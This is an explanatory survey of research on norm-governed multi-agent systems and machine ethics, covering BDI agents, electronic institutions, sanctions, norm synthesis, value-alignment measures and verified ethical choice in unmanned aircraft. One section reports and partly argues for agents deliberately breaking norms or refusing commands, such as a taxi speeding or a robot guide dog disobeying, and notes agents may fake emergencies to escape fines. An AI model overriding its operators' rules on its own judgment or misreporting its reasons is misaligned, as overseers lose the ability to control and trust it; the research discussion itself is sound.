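# Norms and machine ethics in multi-agent systems research at AAMAS

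## What norm-governed agents are and who studies them

Normative multi-agent systems are groups of software agents that operate under rules, much as people do under laws, contracts and customs. The artificial intelligence researchers who study them borrow heavily from law, sociology and logic. Researchers in a neighbouring field, machine ethics, study and build machines that take ethics into account in their decisions. The two groups meet at AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, and at a workshop on norms and ethics that often accompanies it.

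### Open systems

Much of this research starts from the practical difficulty of systems in which no single designer controls all the programs and nobody can look inside them all. In an online auction, for example, one company may run the auction house while dozens of others write the bidding programs. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, call such a system open if outsiders do not know how its members work internally, the members need not share a measure of success, and nobody can predict how they will behave and interact.

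An agent in an open system may break a rule by accident, or on purpose because following the rule would keep it from its goal. The designer of a closed system can rewrite a program that misbehaves, but the operator of an open system such as an auction must govern the agents using only their visible behavior (their bids, their messages and whether the winner pays).

### Agents and BDI agents

An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives it four properties: it runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative. One example in the paper is a digital assistant that sorts its user's email by importance, notices a message accepting the user's paper for a conference, and starts looking into travel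 without being asked.

Many researchers go further and build agents using concepts that normally apply to people, such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings addressed the objection that this is mere anthropomorphism. They borrowed an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is coherent, but it doesn't help us because we already understand the switch. Such language becomes useful when a program is too complicated for a mechanical explanation to be practical.

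The best-known design of this kind is the BDI agent, which has explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (goals it is actively pursuing). In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explained the design using an air traffic management system that was then being tested at Sydney airport. The system's beliefs are its record of the world, including wind readings that arrive only from some aircraft at some times. Its desires are the objectives people have set for it, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway. These objectives may conflict. Its intentions are the course of action it has chosen for now.

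Rao and Georgeff argue for storing a program's intentions because circumstances can change at any time. The wind, for example, can shift while the program is still calculating, or while an aircraft is flying towards its assigned slot. A program that works out the best action afresh at every step spends its time calculating and may still end up with an outdated answer, while one that never reconsiders may carry on with a plan that can no longer succeed. Storing an intention allows a compromise, in which the agent keeps to its plan until something significant changes. Designers can set how firmly the agent keeps to its plan. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments, a "single-minded" one drops a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also does so when its desires change.

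The design also appeals to people interested in rules because a BDI agent holds its beliefs and goals as explicit items, so a programmer can add a norm to them and inspect what the agent does with it. But the basic model has nothing social built in, such as a way to represent what other agents expect.

### Norms, institutions and values

A norm is an explicit obligation, permission or prohibition that applies to agents under stated conditions. For example, a buyer is obliged to pay for what she has bought, and passengers are prohibited from riding the train without a ticket. In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025), the agent that leads a programming team is permitted to create new branches of the code.

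The conditions under which a norm applies matter as much as what it requires. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a general scheme in which an individual of a certain kind, in a certain group, ought to perform a certain task in a certain situation. Traffic rules, for example, apply to drivers when they are in traffic. The book also distinguishes norms from habits. Someone alone in an environment may develop regular patterns of behaviour, but a norm regulates how an individual deals with others.

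Permissions are harder to program than obligations or prohibitions, which a programmer can treat as constraints because they rule out some behaviour. A permission changes what an agent may do without penalty but rules nothing out. This is one reason Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, recommended deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, over constraints written separately for each application.

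*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word institution for the special agents or frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain norms. An auction house is a familiar example, and an electronic institution is its software counterpart. Institutions also give actions a meaning they would otherwise lack. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid. Striking the table with a mallet closes a meeting, but only if the person holding the mallet has the power to close meetings. Artikis and colleagues therefore distinguish between what an agent is physically able to do, what it has the institutional power to do, and what it has permission to do. An agent can have the power to do something without having permission. In an example that Andrighetto and colleagues quote, a priest's church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they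 promise to raise their children in his faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is still valid, but he may be punished.

Many norms serve a value, such as equality or safety. A value is something considered worth promoting, and it can be used to compare states of the world. A speed limit, for example, serves safety. Andrighetto and colleagues treat values as the link between an agent's private motives and its society. An agent that shares the value behind a norm has a reason to comply that other agents lack, because breaking the norm would also go against its own standards. Values can also conflict, as when someone outside a burning house must choose between rescuing a victim and staying alive.

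### Why agents can choose to break a norm

The standard definitions of a normative multi-agent system came out of two meetings. In the definition from a 2005 symposium in Hatfield, England, agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms", and the normative system specifies how far the agents may change those norms. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-agent Systems*, the announcement for a March 2007 seminar at the German computer science centre, adopted this definition. After four days of discussion, the seminar's participants, about thirty researchers, agreed on a new wording, which Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) recorded in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*. Under the new definition, a normative multi-agent system is one organised by "mechanisms to represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce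 norms", together with mechanisms for deliberating about norms and for detecting when agents violate or fulfil them.

The new definition drops the phrase about deciding but still assumes that agents can violate norms, since otherwise there would be no violations to detect. It also has a different emphasis. Boella and colleagues described a move from a "legalistic" view, in which an authority imposes norms from above and backs them with sanctions, to an "interactionist" one, in which norms also emerge from interactions among the agents. They illustrated this with the online game EverQuest, whose owner, Sony, had meant a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable. Nearly 200 players from rival guilds joined forces and almost killed it. Sony stepped in to save the monster, lost much of its players' trust, and let them win the next day. The players had organised themselves around an aim that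 the designers had not intended or foreseen.

Researchers use the term regimentation for making violations of a norm impossible, so that agents have no choice but to comply. This works well enough for some norms. For example, a gate that opens only for a valid ticket keeps most people without one off the platform. Obligations are harder to regiment. As Andrighetto and colleagues point out, the only sure way to make an autonomous agent do something is to force its action, and then it is no longer autonomous. A seller can withhold the goods from a buyer who hasn't paid, or refuse to deal with the buyer again, but the buyer still decides whether to pay.

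Treating violations as impossible is also a problem because they will eventually occur in an open system, and the specification will contain no instructions for handling them.

A more contentious argument is that agents sometimes ought to break norms. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. In another, a robot guide dog refuses the command to cross on a green light because a car is running the red. Nobody can write rules that cover every such situation in advance, except in small controlled environments. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of intentional violation, each of which calls for a different response:

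| Kind of disobedience | Example | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Penalise it and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds in a medical emergency | Record the violation and waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that serve public health | Penalise it, and log it as a signal that the norm may need reform |
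| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines do not matter | Penalise it, and ignore it when considering reform |

Violations thus carry information about the norms themselves, which regimentation would destroy. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that operators will be tempted to regiment more as life moves online, where blocking an action is easier than in the physical world, and that this can infringe people's rights and make society less safe. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not build or test a system. They also assume that the institution sorts violations correctly, which is a strong assumption because agents have an incentive to plead an emergency to escape a fine. A taxi that is free to break a norm to save a passenger is also free to speed for convenience. Whether this freedom is worth having depends partly on how well the institution can check an agent's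 reasons and partly on how well the agent reasons.

### Norms outside the agent, ethics inside it

The taxi example shows how the research divides between what is outside the agent and what is inside it. The speed limit, the camera, the fine and the decision to waive it are all outside. An institution can run them without knowing how the taxi's software works, and by design, the 2005 definition includes no assumptions about an agent's inner workings. The reasoning that weighs a passenger's life against the speed limit takes place inside the agent and is the subject of machine ethics.

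Machines can have ethical effects without reasoning about ethics. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use a classification by the philosopher James Moor. A fitness tracker has an ethical impact because it may improve its user's health, but it does no significant reasoning. An implicitly ethical system behaves well because its designers built it to, whereas an explicitly ethical system itself reasons about which action is right. A full moral agent can also decide its own criteria of right and wrong. Researchers currently count only humans in that class, as *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) notes.

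Dennis and Fisher work on explicitly ethical systems. In one of their examples, there is a fire in a smart home at night, and the program that controls the lights has to decide whether to switch them on and attempt an evacuation. They think machines need such reasoning because designers find it increasingly hard to foresee every situation a machine will face. They also want ways to verify that reasoning, because the machine is not a full moral agent and its developer or deployer remains responsible for making sure it reasons well.

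The division is not strict, because an agent can store its own copy of the outside norms. In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, each software agent has a component that checks whether a goal would require a prohibited action or prevent the agent from meeting an obligation. That component takes the norms as given. An agent needs more than this check when its norms conflict, or when every available action breaks one of them.

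### The research community

AAMAS was formed by merging three meetings: the International Conference on Autonomous Agents, the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (where Rao and Georgeff had presented their BDI paper) and a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages. It first met in Bologna in 2002. The workshop on norms, COIN (coordination, organisations, institutions and norms), first took place at AAMAS 2006 in Hakodate, Japan, according to its list of past editions. In their first call for papers, the organisers presented COIN as a continuation of two workshops from AAMAS 2005, ANIREM and OOOP. The organisers added ethics in 2020, which turned COIN into COINE. According to the 2026 announcement, *International Workshop on Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms and Ethics*, they also put "governance" into the full title as the aim that united the various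 strands of work.

The community is small. AAMAS has an area for the same five subjects in its main programme, and IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) reports 53 submissions to it, with 25% accepted as full papers. Only one of the eleven areas drew fewer submissions. Generative and agentic AI, which the chairs introduced as an area that year in response to the rise of language models, drew 191, more than three times as many, and 18% of them became full papers. The chairs call the area counts approximate, and the counts add up to more than the 1,359 papers that the committee reviewed, so they indicate only relative size.

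The COINE workshop now covers language models as well. Its *Papers Accepted for Presentation* lists nineteen papers for 2026. Some, such as *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* and *Social norm dynamics in a behavioral epidemic model*, continue the older programme. Others, such as *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* and *Agent Contracts*, take up newer subjects. *Agent Contracts* offers a formal framework for autonomous AI systems with limited resources. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, also on the list, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan observe that developers of autonomous vehicles, service robots and chatbots often claim that their products do some form of ethical reasoning. The field has no agreed standards for testing such claims or for comparing machines' normative competence, meaning their ability to recognise a community's norms and act on them.

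## How norms are written, enforced and matched to values

### Social laws

The simplest way to govern a group of agents is to fix the rules before they start running. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such rules, which they called social laws. A social law forbids certain actions in certain states, and the designer builds it into every agent. According to *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022), the original aim was to let a team of robots work together without conflicts. In a warehouse, for example, a social law might require every robot to keep to the right in the corridors.

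A useful law has to prevent collisions and still let each robot get its work done. Shoham and Tennenholtz defined the second requirement precisely by choosing certain "focal" states, such as standing at a loading bay. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent in one focal state must always be able to reach another, whatever the other agents do. A law that banned all movement would prevent every collision but fail this test.

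Social laws suit closed systems. An auction house running an open system, for example, cannot build its rules into bidding programs that other companies wrote. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) point out in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* that even in a closed system, a designer who fixes the norms in advance may have to redesign every agent when circumstances change.

### An auction house in software

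An electronic institution builds rules into the environment where agents interact. *Electronic Institutions Development Environment* (Esteva, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a set of rules that establish what agents may and may not do, and the consequences of their actions. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona built two tools for creating and running these institutions. Designers specify the rules in ISLANDER, a graphical editor presented at AAMAS 2002, and AMELI, presented at AAMAS 2004, runs the resulting institution.

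To specify an auction house in ISLANDER, a designer first lists the roles, which here are buyer, auctioneer and clerk. The auctioneer and the clerk work for the house, while the buyers are programs from outside. The designer then divides the business of the house into scenes. A scene is a conversation with a fixed structure, in which only certain roles may send certain messages at each point. A simple house needs three:

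| Scene | Roles | Permitted messages | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Buyer, clerk | Buyer asks to enter; clerk accepts or refuses | Accepted buyers go to the auction |
| Auction | Buyers, auctioneer | Auctioneer opens a lot; buyers bid; auctioneer declares it sold | Winners go to settlement; others may leave |
| Settlement | Buyer, clerk | Buyer pays; clerk confirms | Buyer leaves with the goods |

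The last column contains the transitions, which determine who can move from one scene to another and when. Finally, the designer adds norms that connect an event in one scene with a duty in another. For example, if the auctioneer declares a lot sold to a buyer for 100 euros, that buyer is obliged to pay 100 euros in the settlement scene.

AMELI can run any institution specified in ISLANDER, so the designer does not have to write new software for each one. It gives every visiting agent a program called a governor, and the agent can communicate with other agents only through its governor. Suppose a buyer bids 110 euros. The governor checks that the agent is in the auction scene as a buyer, that bidding is open, and that 110 euros is more than the current bid. If so, it passes the bid on. If the bid wins, the governor records that the buyer owes 110 euros.

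Because an ISLANDER specification is formal, its designers can also check it for mistakes before any agent joins. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) uses model checking, which explores all of a system's possible runs to prove that a stated property holds. For the auction house, designers could try to prove that no buyer can get stuck in a scene.

### Regimentation and sanctions

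The governor regiments the rules of bidding by blocking any bid made out of turn before it reaches the auctioneer. Obligations such as the duty to pay are harder to regiment, but the auction house can collect payment without relying on the buyer to make it. The house requires a deposit at registration, blocks any bid larger than the deposit, and deducts the price as soon as the auctioneer declares the lot sold.

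No winner can then default, but buyers have to tie up money for lots they may not win, and those without ready cash stay away. A buyer who discovers that the lot is a forgery has already paid for it. Some researchers object to regimentation in general because it limits agents' autonomy, or deny that a fully regimented system operates through norms at all. Morris-Martin and colleagues survey these arguments. Montes and Sierra are more willing to accept regimentation, arguing that perfect enforcement is often technically possible in a virtual environment even though it is rare in real life.

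The alternative is a sanction, a penalty or reward that follows a violation or an act of compliance. The house lets buyers bid without a deposit and fines those who fail to pay on time. This opens the auction to more buyers and lets the house excuse those with a good reason for not paying, but the fine has to be large enough to deter the rest. Suppose a buyer regrets a bid and would save 100 euros by not paying. If the house catches and fines half of all defaulters, a buyer who cares only about money will default unless the fine is more than 200 euros.

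The house must also pay for monitoring and punishment. It could leave some of this work to the agents, but an agent that bears the cost of punishing others may ignore a violation. Morris-Martin and colleagues report that a society needs enough enforcers to make violators comply, but that some researchers expect the cost of enforcement to outweigh its benefits if there are too many enforcers.

Montes and Sierra note that regimentation can also be treated as the extreme case of a sanction, in which the chance of detection is 100%. But detection alone does not prevent violations. A buyer who saves 100 euros by defaulting and is certain to be fined 20 euros still gains 80 euros, and so has a reason to default.

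### Computing a norm

Both enforcement methods assume that the designer knows which norm to enforce, but often she knows only what she wants to achieve. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a traffic system meant to avoid collisions. "Do not collide" would be useless as a norm because no driver directly controls whether a collision happens, so the designer needs a norm about something drivers do control, such as their speed.

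Norm synthesis means computing a set of norms that achieves a stated aim for the whole system. A program takes the aim and information about how the agents behave, such as a complete model or a set of recordings, and searches through the possible norms. It returns one or more norms that achieve the aim, or reports that none exist.

Dell'Anna and colleagues study how to synthesize norms from traces, which are recorded sequences of states labelled good or bad by whether the aim was met. Each norm has three parts: a condition that triggers it, a forbidden or required state, and a deadline. For example, a car that has entered a school zone (the condition) must not exceed 30 km/h (the forbidden state) until it leaves (the deadline). The program must choose the three parts so that every bad trace violates the norm and no good trace does. This is sometimes impossible. If the good trace runs through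 states A, B and C, and the bad one through A, A, B and C, no norm of this form is violated by only the bad trace.

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a proposed norm fits the traces is easy, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is efficient in every case, meaning that its running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input. Such a method would also lead to efficient solutions for every other problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and logic puzzles. The result concerns the worst case, so a program may still find norms quickly for many real sets of traces.

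The proof encodes 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, as a set of traces. The solver of the puzzle must choose truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Dell'Anna and colleagues create two states for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and add traces that force exactly one of the two to count as a deadline. Each clause becomes a good trace that starts with the norm's condition, passes through the three states named in the clause, and ends in the forbidden state. That trace complies with the norm only if one of the three states is a deadline, which happens only if at least one part of the clause is true. Finding the norm therefore also solves the puzzle.

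When people already accept a norm that does not work, a designer may want the smallest change that would fix it. This problem is also NP-complete.

Synthesis becomes harder still when norms have to change with circumstances. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) describe a producer that can make one item at a time for two customers who both keep asking for it. A fixed norm either always excludes one customer or allows the producer to ignore one forever. A norm that gives the customers priority in turn serves both. They proved that finding such norms is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case.

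### Norms that self-interested drivers keep

A norm that would achieve its aim if agents followed it may still fail because they do better by ignoring it. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for norms that are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone follows such a norm, nobody gains by switching to another.

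They simulated a junction of two roads on a grid of seven by seven cells. Each car sees four cells around its front and can either go or stop. The cars start without norms, so they crash. After a crash, a monitoring program looks at the situation one step earlier and writes the possible norms for it. For two cars meeting at the junction there are four: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. The program hands each norm to a quarter of the cars and watches what happens. A car scores 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it moves on safely. After each round of 200 time steps, norms with above-average scores spread according to this rule:

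new share = old share + old share × (norm's score − average score)

In one example, half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. The first norm scores 0.25 and the second 0.6, for an average of 0.425. Because the second norm scores above average, the share of cars following it rises from 50% to about 59% in one round.

Morales and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times. The cars settled on a stable set of norms after 54 rounds on average, and the program identified 64 kinds of situation. Where one of two cars had to stop, the cars adopted "give way to the right" 49% of the time and "give way to the left" 51% of the time. Either works as long as everyone does the same, much like driving on the left or the right. In traffic jams they always learned to stop. When following a moving car, they learned to stop and keep a safe distance 90% of the time. In the other 10% they kept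 going, because the car in front does not always brake and the time saved can be worth the risk. (One table in the paper swaps these two figures, but a later experiment agrees with the text.)

To test stability, they started 100 more simulations with all the cars following one of these sets of norms, and introduced cars with rival norms in every round. The original set won in all 100.

The results depended heavily on the score given to a safe stop. When it was 0, the same as for a crash, the cars settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. At 0.7 or 0.8, they avoided up to 93% of collisions. At 1, the same as for moving, they avoided every collision by standing still indefinitely.

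The cars in these experiments always obey the norm they currently hold. Their self-interest affects only how successful norms spread, so the experiments do not show how an agent would behave if it could break its norm for its own gain. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot produce norms for an aim the agents do not share, such as avoiding collisions among drivers who do not mind them. They planned to add sanctions for such cases.

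### Measuring a norm against a value

The motionless cars followed a stable norm and were completely safe, but they never reached their destinations. A designer who cares about more than one value needs to measure how well a norm serves each of them. Sierra, Osman and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Value alignment* (2021), having first presented it at an AAMAS workshop in 2019.

Each step from one state of the world to the next receives a number between −1 and +1, depending on how much better or worse the new state is by the value in question. For someone who values equality between men and women, for example, a step towards equal pay gets a positive number. A norm changes where the steps lead. Under a 20% income tax, payday leads to a state in which a worker has gained only 80% of her salary. The degree of alignment between a norm and a value is the average change in preference over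 all the steps that are possible under the norm:

degree of alignment = (sum of the preference changes over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps in all paths)

In an invented example, an auction house limits each buyer to one lot a day, and we want to know how well this norm serves equality among buyers. Suppose only two paths are possible. On the first, two small buyers win lots, and the preference changes are +0.5 and +0.3. On the second, a rich buyer gets a second lot by having a friend bid for him (−0.4), a small buyer wins a lot (+0.1), and the last lot goes unsold (0). The changes add up to 0.8 on the first path and −0.3 on the second. Dividing the total of 0.5 by the five steps gives a degree of alignment of 0.1, which means the norm serves equality only slightly.

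This calculation treats both paths as equally likely. If the rich buyer cheats nine times out of ten and we weight the paths to match, the result falls to about −0.07, which means the norm works against equality. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using probabilities where they are known. The method of averaging also affects the result. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) average within each path first and then across paths, which would give 0.15 in the invented example instead of 0.1. Larger worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues estimate the degree of alignment from a random sample.

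They tried the measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a tax that took a larger share of larger winnings. They also wrote four formulas for what a player might mean by "equality", ranging from caring only about the gap between the players to caring only about her own gain. When one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the rising tax ranked first for players who cared only about the gap. It never ranked first for players who cared only about their own gain.

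Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, used the measure as a target for norm synthesis. They simulated a society of 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade tax. A common fund collects taxes and fines, earns 5% and pays everything back. The norms set the tax rate for each of five wealth groups, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the size of the fine. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far, searched for the best settings. To score each candidate, they simulated 500 paths of ten steps and looked only at the final state, whereas the original formula averages over every step.

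They measured equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. They measured fairness by the proportion of evaders who ended up in the poorest group. Both scores run from −1 to +1.

| Norms optimised for | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The norms for equality taxed every group at between 20% and 35%. They brought almost everyone to the same level of wealth, but only about a third of the evaders ended up in the poorest group. The norms for fairness taxed the poorest group at 1% and the two richest, where undetected evaders tended to end up, at about 70%. The middle group received the largest share of the fund.

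Montes and Sierra also calculated how much each norm contributed, by comparing the score with and without it in every combination of the others. Fines contributed 0.41 to fairness but only 0.01 to equality, so a designer who cared only about equality could almost do without them.

The norms that scored high for fairness also made law-abiding agents poorer, and most of those agents fell into the lower half of the original range of wealth. Few people would call that fair. The algorithm arrived at these norms because the fairness formula counted only what happened to the evaders.

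### Who chooses the values

In this approach, the designer decides which values count and what each one means, as Montes and Sierra state openly. The choice matters, since economists have many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, as Osman (2025) notes in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*. She and her colleagues are trying to learn such meanings from the people concerned. At a hospital in Barcelona, they are asking doctors to mark which treatments promote or harm four principles of medical ethics, and they plan to use an algorithm to find the formulas that best fit the answers.

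Even if everyone agreed on the meanings, someone would still have to combine their preferences. In another invented example, one norm scores 0.9 for Ana and −0.3 for Ben, while a second scores 0.2 for both. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for whoever does worst. Sierra and colleagues left the choice of method open, and Osman reports that work on combining people's values is only beginning. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) use an algorithm that pursues several values of different agents at once, which avoids optimising one at the expense of the rest but still requires a list of values to start from.

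Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (AAMAS 2026), propose treating values as open to change. They consider systems of people, organisations and the software agents that act for them. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values are aligned. Two processes move it towards equilibrium. In norm revision, the organisation changes its norms, for example by dropping a vaccination requirement after a pandemic ends. In value reflection, members reconsider how much each value matters to them, or become aware of a preference they had not noticed. Neither process ends, because members come and go and circumstances change.

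This answers part of the objection, because the designer's first choice of values is no longer final and members who disagree with a norm have a way to get it changed. But the organisation must still combine members' preferences when it revises a norm, and Ajmeri and colleagues leave the method to future research. Value reflection also carries the risk that an organisation could reach equilibrium by pressing its members to want what the norms already require. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be transparent and to preserve people's autonomy, but they propose a research agenda and have not built a system that does this.

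They also say that researchers lack the measures needed to tell how far a system is from equilibrium. Existing ones mostly track how often agents comply and what enforcement costs. Ajmeri and colleagues identify three gaps:

- **Reasons for compliance.** No measure separates agents who comply because they have accepted a norm from those who fear the sanction.
- **Effect on values.** No adequate measure captures how far norms promote or harm values in such a system. The degree of alignment is an attempt at this, but it requires a model of the world and a formula for each value, and a real organisation rarely has either.
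- **Change over time.** No measure describes whether the gap between norms and values is growing, shrinking or swinging back and forth.

The first gap matters for enforcement. If 95% of passengers wear masks during a pandemic, the railway cannot tell from that figure whether they would keep wearing them once the inspectors had gone.

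## How a BDI agent makes and justifies an ethical choice

The designers of a BDI agent can look inside it to find its reasons for acting, which is not possible with people. They can also give the agent a ranking of ethical concerns, have it consult the ranking when it chooses what to do, and prove mathematically that its choices follow the ranking.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied how a BDI agent for an unmanned aircraft could make and justify ethical choices. They wanted to produce evidence that would help a regulator decide whether to certify such an aircraft. Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air if that would save a life, so an aircraft without a pilot needs some substitute for that judgement.

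### When the ordinary plans run out

Dennis and colleagues built a programming language called Ethan by extending an existing BDI language, Gwendolen. An Ethan agent starts with a library of plans that its programmer wrote. These plans follow the Rules of the Air, and Dennis and colleagues assume that they are ethical, so the agent does no ethical reasoning in normal flight. It starts only when no plan fits the situation, or when the agent has tried every plan that fits and still hasn't reached its goal. Then:

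1. The agent sends its current goal to a separate planning program, along with a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the situation.
2. The planner returns new plans, each with a label listing the concerns it might violate.
3. The agent compares the labels using its ethical policy, which ranks the concerns by how grave it is to violate each one, and carries out the most ethical plan.
4. If that plan fails, the agent crosses it off and tries the best of the rest.

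The planner could make the choice itself if it had the ranking, but Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep an aircraft's ethical policy private. They wrote the plans and labels for each test scenario by hand and did not build a general planner.

The concerns depend on the phase of flight. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air.

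### Brake failure on the runway

In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The policy has four concerns, and a higher number means a graver violation: damaging the agent's own aircraft (1), hitting airport hardware (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4). The planner returns three plans:

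| Plan | What it might damage or hit | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, a person | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent first compares the gravest violation that each plan risks. Going straight on risks only one violation, but it is graver than any the other plans risk. Turning right risks a violation ranked 3, while turning left risks none ranked above 2, so the agent turns left. The labels and ranks also justify its choice, since anyone can see from them that both alternatives risked a graver violation.

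If two plans tie on their gravest violation, the agent compares them at each lower rank until it finds a difference. In another scenario, an aircraft low on fuel can land on an empty road or in a field crossed by power lines. Both plans risk damaging critical infrastructure (4), but landing in the field also risks hitting objects on the ground (3), so the agent chooses the road.

The preprint contains two errors. The first clause of the formal definition should compare the concerns that one plan violates (the set S2) with those that the other violates (S1), but it names S2 twice. As printed, the clause could never apply, because no concern in a set can outrank every concern in the same set. The program listing for the runway also reverses the ranks, with 4 for the agent's own aircraft and 1 for the manned one. An agent that applied the rule in the text to those numbers would continue straight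 towards the manned aircraft.

### What model checking proved

Dennis and colleagues used model checking on a third scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require the agent to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three plans:

- turning left, which breaks the turn-right rule (2)
- returning to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4)
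- an emergency landing, which breaks a rule on low flying (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and an aircraft (4).

The agent turns left. When the intruder matches the turn, it returns to base.

In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the model checker covered every combination of plans succeeding and failing. For each of the four concerns, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the agent's chosen plan violates that concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as grave. Each proof explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

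These four properties do not quite prove that the agent picks the best plan. A faulty agent could try the emergency landing before returning to base and still satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. But the landing also endangers things on the ground. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

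*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of this work, describes the result as a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof covers only the step from beliefs, labels and policy to a choice. It would remain valid even if the agent chose badly because its sensors missed the man beside the runway, the planner left "people" off the label for turning right, or the policy ranked the concerns wrongly.

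In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues write that we can show that an agent acts "for the right reasons", even though nobody can show that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. They gave a small humanoid robot a BDI program for ethical decisions and had it keep a second robot, which stood in for a human, from walking into danger. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as its ethical code because the laws are simple and well known.

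Their results also show how quickly verification time grows with the number of tasks. When the robot had two possible tasks to choose between, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They then excluded circular comparisons, in which task A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Even with this restriction, the model had 1,708,076 states and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours.

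### Likelihood and degree of harm

Ethan's ranking does not account for the likelihood or severity of a harm. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, and they label a plan as violating one if there is any risk that it will.

Suppose, in an invented version of the runway case, that a wall blocks the way left. Turning right would almost certainly kill the member of staff. The manned aircraft has 100 people on board but has nearly cleared the runway, so going straight on carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is about 1 for turning right and 0.0001 for going straight on. The agent still turns right, because 3 is less than 4. It also counts violated concerns, not victims, so it rates a plan that would hit ten people no worse than a plan that would hit one.

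The robot that Bremner and colleagues tested measures degrees of safety to some extent. It estimates how close each task would leave the human to danger, and treats two tasks as equally safe if both keep the human beyond a set distance, which was 1.5 metres in most of the tests. But someone has to choose that distance, and the choice affects what the robot does.

Ethan's simplicity helps regulators, who can read its four ranked concerns and argue about them, whereas few people could check a table of probabilities for every possible accident. But this advantage matters little if the ranking gives the wrong answer in cases like the blocked runway, which are probably common because nearly every manoeuvre carries some small risk to people.

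### What can be verified when people disagree

No one can prove that an agent always does the right thing if people cannot agree on what that is. A common response is to ask the people affected for their values, build these into the agent, and have those people approve the result. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, citing a mistake they made themselves as evidence.

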